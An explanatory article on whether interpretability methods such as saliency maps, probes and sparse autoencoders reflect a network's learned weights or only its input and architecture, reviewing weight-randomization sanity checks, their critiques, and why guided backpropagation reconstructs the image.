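# Testing Whether Interpretability Tools Read the Model or Only the Data

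## What it means for an explanation to depend on the model

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. It takes an input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The list of numbers that a layer computes for one input is called an activation. The last layer gives the output, such as a score for each of a thousand kinds of object or a probability for each possible next word in a text.

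Training starts from random initialization, in which a program draws every weight from a simple distribution, such as a bell curve. An algorithm then adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the network's error on example data. Whatever the network has learned lies in the difference between its initial and final weights. People choose the training procedure, but they don't set the final weights by hand or decide what the network learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the field of interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do.

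Researchers have built many tools to explain a network, which is called the target model. A saliency map scores how much each element of the input, such as a pixel, mattered to the target model's output. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the target model's activations, and it yields an accuracy figure. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large set. It yields a catalogue of those units, called latents, and people often interpret each latent as one concept. A verbalizer is a language model that takes in another model's activations and describes them or answers questions about them.

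A randomly initialized network has learned nothing, so none of these tools should find learned concepts in it. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that saliency maps and sparse autoencoders still give plausible interpretations of such networks. The paper lists as an open problem how to distinguish patterns in the input data from the model's own processing, and both from the researchers' own ideas.

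### Four sources of an output

An interpretability tool's output can reflect the input data, the target model's architecture, the tool's own training or knowledge, and what the target model learned. Only the last supports a claim about what the model learned.

The input data alone can be enough to produce a plausible explanation. A photograph of a bird already contains the bird's outline, so a tool that lets the outline through will draw a bird regardless of the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output.

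A network's architecture is the number and size of its layers and how they connect. Many image networks slide one small filter across the whole picture, whether the filter's weights are trained or random. Adebayo and colleagues showed mathematically that in a network with a single 3×3 filter, the gradient at each pixel depends only on which units around that pixel are active. This pattern is different along an edge than in a uniform area, so edges show up in the map even without training. Adebayo and colleagues grant that such a map may tell a user something about the architecture, and advise using it only where knowing about the architecture is enough.

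Trained interpretability tools can add information that does not come from the target model. A probe trains on labelled examples and may learn the task from the labels. A verbalizer is a language model with broad general knowledge, so it may infer the target model's input text and write a sensible description of that text. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found such shortcuts to be severe and prevalent in existing verbalizers.

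A tool T produces an output E = T(x, A, k, w), where x is the input, A the architecture, k anything the tool itself supplies, and w the weights of the target model. We can test whether E carries information about w by replacing the trained weights with random ones while holding x, A and k fixed. If E barely changes, then x, A and k were enough to produce it, and E is not evidence of what the model learned in training. If E changes, the tool has model-dependence, meaning that its output changes when what the target model has learned changes and the input stays the same. Adebayo and colleagues based their weight-randomization test for saliency maps on this comparison. The random network serves as a null model, a system known to lack the learned structure in question.

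Holding k fixed is easy for most saliency maps, because k is just a formula. But a probe or a sparse autoencoder has to be fitted to a particular set of activations. A probe fitted to the trained network would fail on the random one simply because the same positions in the activation represent different things. A fair comparison therefore requires refitting the tool on the random network with the same procedure, data and size.

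A tool can also fail the test and still be accurate, because some properties of a network are the same before and after training. An accurate tool will report these properties both times. Its report is then true of the trained network but gives no information about learning.

### A network with two weights

Adebayo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a linear model that has only two weights, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose the trained weights are (0.1, 5) and a random draw gives (−0.4, 0.3). For the input x = (10, 1), the trained model outputs 1 + 5 = 6 and the random one outputs −4 + 0.3 = −3.7.

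We can score the two inputs in at least three ways. The first is the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each input changes. For this model, the gradient is the pair of weights. The second is the gradient times the input, which multiplies each weight by its input and so gives each input's contribution to the output. The third ignores the model and returns x.

| Map | Trained weights (0.1, 5) | Random weights (−0.4, 0.3) |
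|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0.1, 5) | (−0.4, 0.3) |
| Gradient times input | (1, 5) | (−4, 0.3) |
| Copy of the input | (10, 1) | (10, 1) |

The first two maps change with the weights, but the third, the copy, does not. The copy is also wrong for the trained model, since it ranks x₁ first although x₂ supplied five sixths of the output. For the random model, both the copy and the gradient times the input rank x₁ first. Someone who looked only at the random model could take this agreement for a success, and would need to check the trained model as well to discover the problem.

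The middle row shows that an explanation can depend partly on the model and partly on the input. The two random weights are of similar size, yet the first score is about thirteen times the second in absolute value, mostly because the input x₁ is ten times x₂. Adebayo and colleagues note that, on a full-sized image, the gradient of a random linear model looks like white noise, while integrated gradients, a close relative of the gradient times the input, returns a noisy version of the picture.

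### Why a random network is not an empty one

The activations of a random network can still contain useful information about the input. The layers inside a network are often at least as wide as what they receive, and in that case random weights destroy very little. The two-weight model does lose information because it reduces two numbers to one, so an output of 6 could come from (10, 1) or from (60, 0).

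Suppose a layer multiplies an input x of d numbers by a matrix W of random weights to produce m activations h, where m is at least d. The first k columns of W span a k-dimensional slice of an m-dimensional space. As long as k is smaller than m, that slice has zero volume, so the next random column lands inside it with probability zero. All d columns are therefore linearly independent with probability one. Different inputs then always produce different activations, and the formula x = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀh recovers the input exactly.

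For example, suppose three units have the weights (1, 2), (−1, 1) and (0.5, −3). They turn the input (x₁, x₂) = (10, 1) into the activation (12, −9, 2). Adding the first two entries cancels x₁ and leaves 3x₂ = 3, so x₂ = 1 and x₁ = 12 − 2 = 10. If the layer replaces negative numbers with zero, the −9 becomes 0, but the other two entries still determine both inputs.

Because the recovery formula is linear, any weighted sum of the inputs is also a weighted sum of the entries of h. A linear probe on a wide random linear layer can therefore match any linear probe on the raw input, so high accuracy there mostly reflects information in the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a small demonstration in which a randomly initialized copy of the language model BERT processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and a simple probe on the activations told positive from negative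 with nontrivial accuracy.

There are also theorems for networks with many nonlinear layers, as real networks have. *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (2015) proves that networks with random bell-curve weights preserve the metric structure of the data, roughly which inputs are near each other, well enough for stable recovery of the input. The output must be large enough relative to the intrinsic dimension of the data, a condition that fails at a final layer with only class labels. Each layer still distorts distances, shrinking them most between inputs at a small angle to each other.

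*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in transformers, the design behind most current language models, two different prompts almost surely lead to different activations at the last token. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their activations as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong kind of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. The paper rules out the first case by constructing weights that separate the prompts. Random initialization therefore has probability zero of producing a collision, where both prompts give the same activations. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, preserves this property because a step cannot map a region of positive volume onto a set of zero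 volume. The proof requires smooth activation functions and excludes contrived cases such as two tokens with identical starting vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues also found no collisions in billions of tests on six language models, and their algorithm reconstructed the exact prompt from the activations at a single layer.

The random transformer and the trained one both keep all the information in the prompt, and neither can hold more than that. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) explains this limit with the data-processing inequality. For a property T, a sentence S and a representation R that a network computes from S, I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S), where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The two sides are equal if no two sentences share a representation. Information that is present may still be very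 hard to extract, and a trained network can differ from a random one in how easy it makes extraction. *Before the Choice* (2026) concludes that researchers should study how a model represents, organizes and possibly uses information that was already in its input.

Training may even make the input harder to recover. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how much of the variance in a layer's input a linear decoder could rebuild from the layer's output. They compared layers' trained weights with random weights on identical inputs in 13 image classifiers. Averaged over layers, the trained weights kept less of the input in 10 of the 13. The differences are modest, ranging from −0.103 to +0.039, and six of the ten negative ones are about 0.01 or less in size, roughly the sensitivity of the method.

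A difference caused by the inputs to a network's layers can easily be mistaken for an effect of what those layers learned. In one comparison, a network trained to sort small images into 10 classes kept 0.98 of the variance at its last convolutional layer, while the same design trained on 100 classes kept 0.75. The average gap between the two networks across all layers was 0.124 with trained weights and 0.123 with random ones, so almost all of the difference came from the layers' inputs rather than their own weights.

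### Dependence, use and completeness

Passing a model-dependence test shows only that the weights influence a tool's output. A program that printed the sum of all the weights would pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats ruling out explanations that also fit a random network as a low bar. Model-dependence is necessary but not sufficient to support a claim about learned computation. Two other properties are easy to confuse with it.

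An explanation can depend on the target model even if the model doesn't use what the tool found. Imagine a trained network that computes a = 3x₁ and b = 5x₂ and then outputs only b. If a tool reports how strongly a responds to x₁, its answer depends on the model, because the answer would change if training had produced a 2 instead of the 3. But setting a to zero doesn't change the output. Barez and colleagues call such material "leftover" information from earlier processing.

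*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the tokens that cover the objects, yet replacing those tokens' activations with ones from another image did not affect the prediction. In the middle layers, the same kind of swap flipped predictions, although probes recovered little about the count there. Amnesic probing deletes the information that a probe relies on and measures how the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarizes the main result of this method as showing that a probe's performance need not correlate with how much the information matters to the task.

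Evidence that a model uses a feature does not show that the model learned to do so either. The random two-weight model above uses x₁, which contributes −4 to its output of −3.7, and setting x₁ to zero would change the output substantially. A causal experiment therefore needs a random network for comparison as much as a saliency map does.

The other property is completeness, which is how much of the behaviour an explanation accounts for. In the trained two-weight model, the gradient times the input gives 1 and 5, which add up to the whole output of 6. A map that showed only the 5 would depend on the model and describe something the model uses, but it would leave out a sixth of the output. For tools that rebuild activations, such as sparse autoencoders, Barez and colleagues measure completeness by putting the rebuilt activations into the target model. The score is 1 if the model then performs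 as well as before, and 0 if it does no better than with those activations knocked out.

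## Saliency maps from networks with randomized weights

Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps from networks with trained and random weights, using methods popular in 2018. One network was Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its five best guesses include the right label for 93.9% of test images. They also trained small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, which contains pictures of clothes. Some were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. The others were multilayer perceptrons, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the layer below. On MNIST, the convolutional design reached 99.2% accuracy and the multilayer perceptron reached 98.7%.

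All the main methods in the study use gradients. The plainest map is the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel. SmoothGrad averages such maps over many noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline image x̄, usually a black one, and follows the class score S along a straight line to the real image x:

IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

The integral is the average gradient along that line. The factor in front multiplies this average by the input, so the method is a refined version of the gradient times the input.

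Guided backpropagation works backwards from the class score to the pixels like an ordinary gradient calculation, but it also sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU (a unit that replaces negative numbers with zero). GradCAM stops at the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradient over each filter's output to get a weight, takes the weighted sum of the filter outputs, and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse heat map. Guided GradCAM adds detail by multiplying this heat map by the guided backpropagation map.

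### The two tests and the measures of similarity

In the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues redrew a network's weights in two ways, using a bell curve with its tails cut off. A uniform distribution gave the same results. Cascading randomization starts with the layer nearest the output and works down towards the pixels until no trained weights remain, which took 17 steps for Inception v3. Layer-by-layer randomization redraws a single layer and leaves the others trained.

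In the label test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that there was no real relationship between image and label to learn. They trained a network on these images until it got more than 95% of the training set right. Such a network has memorized its examples and does no better than chance on new ones. They then computed maps for the same test images from this network and from one trained on the true labels. Since both networks were trained, a difference between their maps comes from what they learned and not from training itself.

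Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. The first two are Spearman rank correlations, one computed with the signs of the scores and one with absolute values. Spearman rank correlation compares the order of the pixels when each map is sorted by score, giving 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated ones. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of the two maps by their average, contrast and pattern. The fourth is the correlation between the maps' histograms of gradients, which record the directions in which brightness changes in each part of a map. To calibrate the measures, the researchers compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise, and all four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

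### Which methods passed

Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps did not change in any of the networks, however many layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues also tried guided backpropagation on a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. The maps from the trained network and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable.

The plain gradient and GradCAM passed because their maps changed substantially, but GradCAM's result depended on the measure. On structural similarity, its scores for Inception v3 were close to those of the two guided methods, at the top of the range.

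Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized. Three of the measures also showed that the maps were similar to the originals, but the rank correlation of their signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

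The label test, which used a network trained on random labels, gave similar results. Gradient, SmoothGrad and GradCAM maps changed. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The integrated gradients map changed sign in many places but kept the shape of the digit, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could easily mistake it for a legitimate explanation.

The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM most resembled the output of the edge detector. When Adebayo and colleagues blanked out everything in an image except its edges and computed these two maps again, the maps looked much the same. This creates a risk of confirmation bias, because the edges of a bird lie in the region a person expects a bird classifier to use. A map of those edges therefore seems to confirm that the classifier works sensibly.

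### How the input gets into the map

Guided backpropagation fails because it partly reconstructs the image, as the next section explains. Integrated gradients and gradient times input have a simpler problem. Both multiply gradients by pixel values, so the parts of a picture where pixels are zero stay dark in the map whatever the network has learned. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers instead of gradients, the structure of the image dominated the product, especially in images with many zero-valued pixels.

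A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a fifth of an image's pixels are white (value 1) and the rest are black (value 0). Multiplying the image by two unrelated sets of random gradients gives two maps. When the pixels of each map are ranked by absolute value on a scale from 0 to 1, the black pixels tie at an average rank of 0.4, and the white ones have an average rank of 0.9. This gap is the same in both maps and contributes 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.04 to the variance of the ranks. The order among the white pixels is random and contributes only 0.2 × 0.2²/12 ≈ 0.0007. The rank correlation is therefore 0.04/0.0407, or about 0.98, even though the maps share no information about any model.

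If the signs are kept, each white pixel ranks above or below the black ones at random, so the expected correlation is zero. Taking absolute values first makes the same two maps correlate almost perfectly.

Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, who invented integrated gradients with Qiqi Yan, made this point in an early reply. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) report in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the reply showed integrated gradients passes the cascading test if one compares signed scores. The rank correlations in the original study agree. The sign is also a meaningful part of the method's output, because it indicates whether a pixel raised or lowered the class score. The reply is therefore correct about signed scores, but it does not help a person who sees a bird in a heat map without signs.

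*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) tested the explanation by removing the factor (x − x̄) from integrated gradients. On an Inception network, the maps without the factor looked random from the third step of the cascade onwards, while the maps with it kept the outline. Structural similarity was almost half as high without the factor. The result is what one would expect from the arithmetic, though the numbers come from about ten images.

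They also trained the language model BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The integrated gradients explanations changed after randomization with or without the factor, and their typical similarity to the originals was close to zero. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and an explanation adds up the scores for those numbers to get one score per word. The list has no outline to preserve, and positive and negative scores tend to cancel in the sum, so the failure on images doesn't carry over to text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing the maps with and without the factor to see how much of the structure comes from the input.

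### Whether the images decide the result

An MNIST image contains only a digit. A good saliency map of a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map of a random network may well do the same, because a random network still represents the input. The two maps can therefore agree even if the saliency method is excellent. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) make this objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and say that ImageNet has a similar problem, since most of its photographs show one centred object.

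They state the objection in the language of causal inference. The task T determines which images X a researcher tests and also what the trained model learns, so it confounds the effect of the model on the map. The remedy is to hold the task fixed and average over tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

S(x; Mₜ) is the map for image x from a model trained on task t, and S(x; M′) is the map from a model with randomized weights. Adebayo and colleagues used only natural tasks, where the two maps may differ little whatever the saliency method.

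Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which a trained network should rely on an unusual part of the image. In one, a network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle, and one network learned to classify the digit and another the shape. A third task paired two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks in all three tasks. In the espresso picture, the network trained on the task had positive scores only on the espresso, while a random network and a network with ordinary ImageNet training had positive scores on both photographs.

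This finding refutes the strongest reading of the 2018 result, that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights. The evidence is a set of example maps that the reader judges by eye, but the maps match the right answer, which is known by design.

This doesn't remove the practical problem. A single artificial task can make the sum Λ(x) large, so the sum shows only whether the weights can ever affect the map, while a doctor needs to know whether they affected the map of a particular X-ray. Yona and Greenfeld draw a different conclusion, that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, because both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient pass it when the tasks are suitable.

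### What randomization leaves intact

Binder and colleagues began with a conflict between two kinds of test. They blurred the 30 patches of an image that a map scored highest, one after another, and measured how quickly the network lost confidence in its answer. Confidence should drop quickly if the map gives the important pixels high scores. Guided backpropagation did better on this test than the gradient, the gradient times the input and integrated gradients, although it does worse than all three on tests that randomize the weights. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also did better than those three on the blurring test. LRP passes the output score back through the network and divides it among each unit's inputs according to their contributions.

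They trace part of the conflict to the measure of similarity. The formula for structural similarity between patches A and B contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. If one map is pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the whole factor. Noise therefore gets nearly the best score a method can get. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so the plain gradient may owe some of its good result to that.

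When the cascade has randomized only the top layers, the network has the form g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower part and g is the random upper part. If φ does not respond to the surface of a lake, no g can respond to it either, so an accurate map will leave the lake dark before and after the randomization. Binder and colleagues found this pattern in VGG-16, another image classifier. With everything above layer 12 random, LRP maps still highlighted the outline of a fish but not the water.

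Strong activations also tend to remain important. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a unit with random weights, and every activation in one group is at least five times every activation in the other. By a theorem in the paper, the weaker group has only a ½ − arctan(5)/π chance, about 6%, of exceeding a positive contribution from the stronger one. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized the weights of one layer near the top of ResNet-34, which has skip connections, the network's class scores stayed highly correlated with the original ones, so a saliency map that barely changed was correct.

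These are good reasons not to read much into the first steps of a cascade, but guided backpropagation still fails, because its maps were also unchanged at the last step, when no trained layer was left. The noise argument doesn't explain a failure either, since noise can only make a method look more sensitive than it is. The paper acknowledges that the blurring test has its own weakness, which is that a partly blurred photograph is unlike anything in the training data. Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should change with the weights. They conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects a map, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

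### Repaired versions of the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two revised versions of the weight-randomization test. The smooth version averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of an image before comparing them, which is meant to remove the noise that gives gradients an advantage. It also randomizes the network starting with the lowest layer, so that trained lower layers cannot preserve the image.

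With this version, gradient-based methods scored worse and guided backpropagation's score hardly changed. The gap between the best and worst methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. So the bias that Binder and colleagues found is real, but averaging removed only about a tenth of the gap.

The efficient version compares only the trained network and the completely random one, and does not ask how similar the maps are. It sorts the scores in each map into bins and computes the entropy of this histogram, ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. The result is the relative increase,

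q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e),

where e is the original map and ê the map from the random network. The idea is that a random network makes less informed predictions, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered.

By this measure, guided backpropagation ranks above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 order. But no method consistently ranked first across four combinations of network and dataset, and in some of them LRP, GradCAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below a map of random numbers. The histogram also doesn't record where the scores are, so if randomization moved every highlight to a different part of the image, the entropy would stay the same and q would be zero.

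Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the tests by checking whether small disturbances left the results unchanged and large ones changed them. A perfect test would score 1. The original scored between 0.52 and 0.69, the smooth version between 0.53 and 0.69, and the efficient version between 0.55 and 0.74. The gains are modest, and many of the differences are within the margin of error.

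The outputs of all ten methods changed to some degree with the weights, and Hedström and colleagues conclude that all ten pass a yes-or-no test of sensitivity. They count any change as a pass, whereas in the 2018 study Adebayo and colleagues expected a substantial one, so the two conclusions don't necessarily conflict. Nobody has established how large a change should count as a pass.

### Recent uses, including on transformers

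Researchers still run the test on new methods, and how they randomize the layers affects the result. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomized four layers of a network cumulatively from the top, cumulatively from the bottom, and one at a time. The correlation with the original map never exceeded 0.30 under cumulative randomization, but it was 0.92 when one particular layer was randomized alone.

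*FedXCrop* (2026) tested a crop disease classifier on 40 images of apple leaves. The numbers are rank correlations with the trained network's saliency map.

| Random layers | GradCAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also the four blocks before it | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because much of its map comes from low-level image structure. But that structure is still present when the whole network is random, and the correlation is then only 0.26. The high values in the first two rows could equally come from the trained layers underneath, as Binder and colleagues would predict.

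*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized only the last three layers of VGG-16. It cites the criticism by Binder and colleagues and calls the test a complementary diagnostic, but it still takes its own methods' low similarity scores as a sign of exceptionally strong dependence on the weights. This is the kind of ranking Binder and colleagues warned against. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes the weights in ten layers and, as a second check, shuffles the image's pixels. An edge detector would easily pass the second check, because its output depends only on the pixels.

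Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. Some saliency methods for these networks pass the randomization test. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports that cascading randomization of the weights destroyed its maps, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found large changes in the maps of a transformer designed to be interpretable.

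Other results are harder to interpret. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a transformer that produces its own saliency map along with each prediction. After full randomization, the new map's ranking of patches was negatively correlated with the old one's, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 0.109, when chance would give 0.10. The two maps still had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which looks like a clear fail, but smooth maps without negative values score high on that measure almost automatically. The rank and overlap figures are therefore the better guide here.

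*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) examines the calculation behind a saliency map separately from the map itself. Methods such as LRP send scores back along many paths through the network, and the map shows only where the paths end. The paper treats the paths as a probability distribution and measures how much the distribution changes when the weights are randomized. On ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, a form of LRP used very different paths after full randomization, about as different as those of two unrelated random networks. Its maps still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals. The calculation had changed with the weights, but this was hard to see in the maps. The paper accepts that the map still fails the randomization test, which is the result that matters to a user who sees only the map.

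### What a pass and a fail support

If a map stays nearly the same when every weight is randomized, then for images of this kind and by this measure, it is no evidence of what the network learned. Anyone who cites the map as proof that a bone-age network examines the wrist could have cited nearly the same map before training. This result does not show that the wrist is unimportant to the network, or that the method would fail on every other kind of image. If only the top layers were randomized, it is too strong to say that the map is no evidence of learning, because the map may show features learned by the lower layers.

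Passing the weight test supports only the claim that the weights influence the map. If the method adds fresh random noise each time, a pass doesn't support even that. Passing the label test supports the slightly stronger claim that the map depends on which labels the network learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist for such methods, warns that a method can pass both tests and still be useless for the task at hand. To find out whether a map highlights the right pixels, researchers need a case where they already know which pixels matter, such as the paired photographs in which only the espresso determined the label.

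## Attribution methods that reconstruct the input image

Guided backpropagation draws sharp outlines even in an untrained network because it calculates gradients slightly differently. It is one of the modified backpropagation methods, which work back from the class score to the pixels as an ordinary gradient calculation does, but use a different rule at some layers. Others include its predecessor, DeconvNet, and most forms of LRP.

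### The rule at a ReLU unit

Let y be the number that a ReLU unit receives from the layer below, and R the number that arrives from the layer above on the way back. In the gradient calculation, R is the rate at which the class score changes with the unit's output. The methods differ in what they pass down:

- The gradient passes R if y > 0, and otherwise zero.
- DeconvNet passes R if R > 0, and otherwise zero.
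- Guided backpropagation passes R if both y > 0 and R > 0, and otherwise zero.

| y | R | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When y = 2 and R = −3, the unit is active and lowers the class score, but both modified rules discard this evidence. When y = −1 and R = 4, the unit is inactive and has no effect on the score, but DeconvNet passes a value through it.

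Zeiler and Fergus introduced DeconvNet in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) as a way to run a network in reverse, from an activation back to the pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) showed that DeconvNet performs the same calculation as the gradient at every layer except the ReLU. Any difference between the maps the two methods produce therefore comes from how they handle the ReLU.

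### Recovering an image from random filters

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analysed a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that computes the class scores. All weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero.

Each filter covers a small patch of the image. Write u for the patch, wᵢ for the filters, and vᵢ for the weight that links filter i at that place to the class score. The patch then contributes to the map as follows:

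- Gradient: the sum of vᵢwᵢ over filters with wᵢ·u > 0.
- DeconvNet: the sum of max(0, vᵢ)wᵢ over all filters.
- Guided backpropagation: the sum of max(0, vᵢ)wᵢ over filters with wᵢ·u > 0.

Guided backpropagation sums the active filters, each weighted by a multiplier that is never negative. A filter is active only if its dot product with the image patch is positive, so the average of the active filters points in the direction of the patch. As the number of filters grows, the weighted sum approaches that same direction, whatever the class, and the overlapping patches add up to the image. The gradient's multipliers are negative as often as positive, so its terms cancel and leave noise. DeconvNet's multipliers are never negative, but it includes filters that point in every direction, and these cancel too.

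An example with eight filters shows this. The filters have length 1 and point every 45° around a circle, starting at (1, 0), with multipliers that alternate between −1 and +1. For the patch (2, 1), the active filters are (0.71, −0.71), (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1). The gradient is (0.41, −1), almost at right angles to the patch. The four filters that DeconvNet uses cancel exactly. Guided backpropagation gives (1.41, 0), whose cosine with the patch is 0.89. A second class with all the multipliers reversed has the opposite gradient, (−0.41, 1), but guided backpropagation gives (1, 1), whose cosine with the patch is 0.95. Guided backpropagation therefore gives a rough copy of the input for both classes, even though their weights are opposite.

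The number of filters needed for an error of ε grows as p/ε², where p is the number of weights in a filter. Local connections matter because they keep p small. A 3×3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, so Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough for an error below 0.1. A unit connected to every pixel of a 224×224 colour image has 150,528 weights, so by the same formula it would take millions of units. In a test on a photograph of a cat, guided backpropagation recovered the image from a random convolutional layer with 256 filters but produced noise for a fully connected layer with 4,096 units. Even with the image reduced to 64×64 pixels, 70,000 fully connected units did worse than 64 convolutional filters.

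DeconvNet needs max-pooling to reconstruct the image. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest output in each small window, and during the backward pass the value goes only to the unit that supplied that output. Because ReLU outputs are never negative, that unit is usually active. Pooling thus removes most of the inactive filters that had cancelled the sum, so DeconvNet behaves more like guided backpropagation. When applied to a random network, DeconvNet produced a recognizable cat with a pooling layer but only noise without one. The reconstruction is imperfect because some windows contain no active unit and others contain several, of which only one is kept. Nie and colleagues suggest that this may explain the odd textures in DeconvNet maps.

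The theorem's limit is the image itself only if all patches have the same length. If the lengths differ, the calculation scales every patch to the same length before adding it, which strengthens the faint parts of the picture. Adding more random layers changes the result little, because the values that arrive at the first layer are still roughly independent and centred on zero. In a VGG-16 with random weights, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet both reproduced fine detail.

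The weights need not follow a bell curve. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) prove a similar result for filters that are equally likely to point in any direction, and extend it to LRP. On VGG-16, weights drawn from a ring gave maps that matched the input about as well as bell-curve weights did. Weights each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which favours diagonal directions, gave a much poorer match.

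### Trained networks and class sensitivity

Trained filters favour some directions over others. First-layer filters mostly respond to edges, so a patch of plain background activates few of them and disappears from the map. Higher layers remove more patches. Nie and colleagues therefore describe the map of a trained network as a partial recovery of the image.

To find out which layers filter out the background, they gave VGG-16 trained weights up to a certain layer and random weights above it. More of the background disappeared as they included more trained convolutional layers. From the last convolutional block onwards, adding trained layers made almost no difference, even though the fully connected layers at the top compute the class scores.

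Nie and colleagues also compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images. On average, the gradient maps were much further apart than the guided backpropagation or DeconvNet maps. This was true for both the trained and random networks, so a large distance does not show that the gradient map is informative. A small distance is stronger evidence, because it suggests that the map depends little on the class. They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly, so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the other two hardly changed.

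The explanation for trained networks is weaker than the theorem. Nie and colleagues plotted the incoming weights of two units in the first fully connected layer, found similar histograms, and inferred that all units in that layer send nearly the same map back to the pixels. But two units can have the same histogram and still assign those weights to different inputs, so the experiments support the conclusion better than this inference does.

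Their claim that these maps are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions is also too strong. The convolutional layers determine which patches remain in the maps, and they learned to do this in training. This fits Yona and Greenfeld's finding that training on a suitable task moved the positive scores to the espresso.

Guided backpropagation maps depend on a network's early layers. When Nie and colleagues randomized only the first layer of a trained VGG-16, the map became blurry. Adebayo and colleagues reported that the maps stayed the same even after complete randomization, but Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that a bug in that study's code had kept guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps identical when early layers were randomized. The study's result for the later layers still stands.

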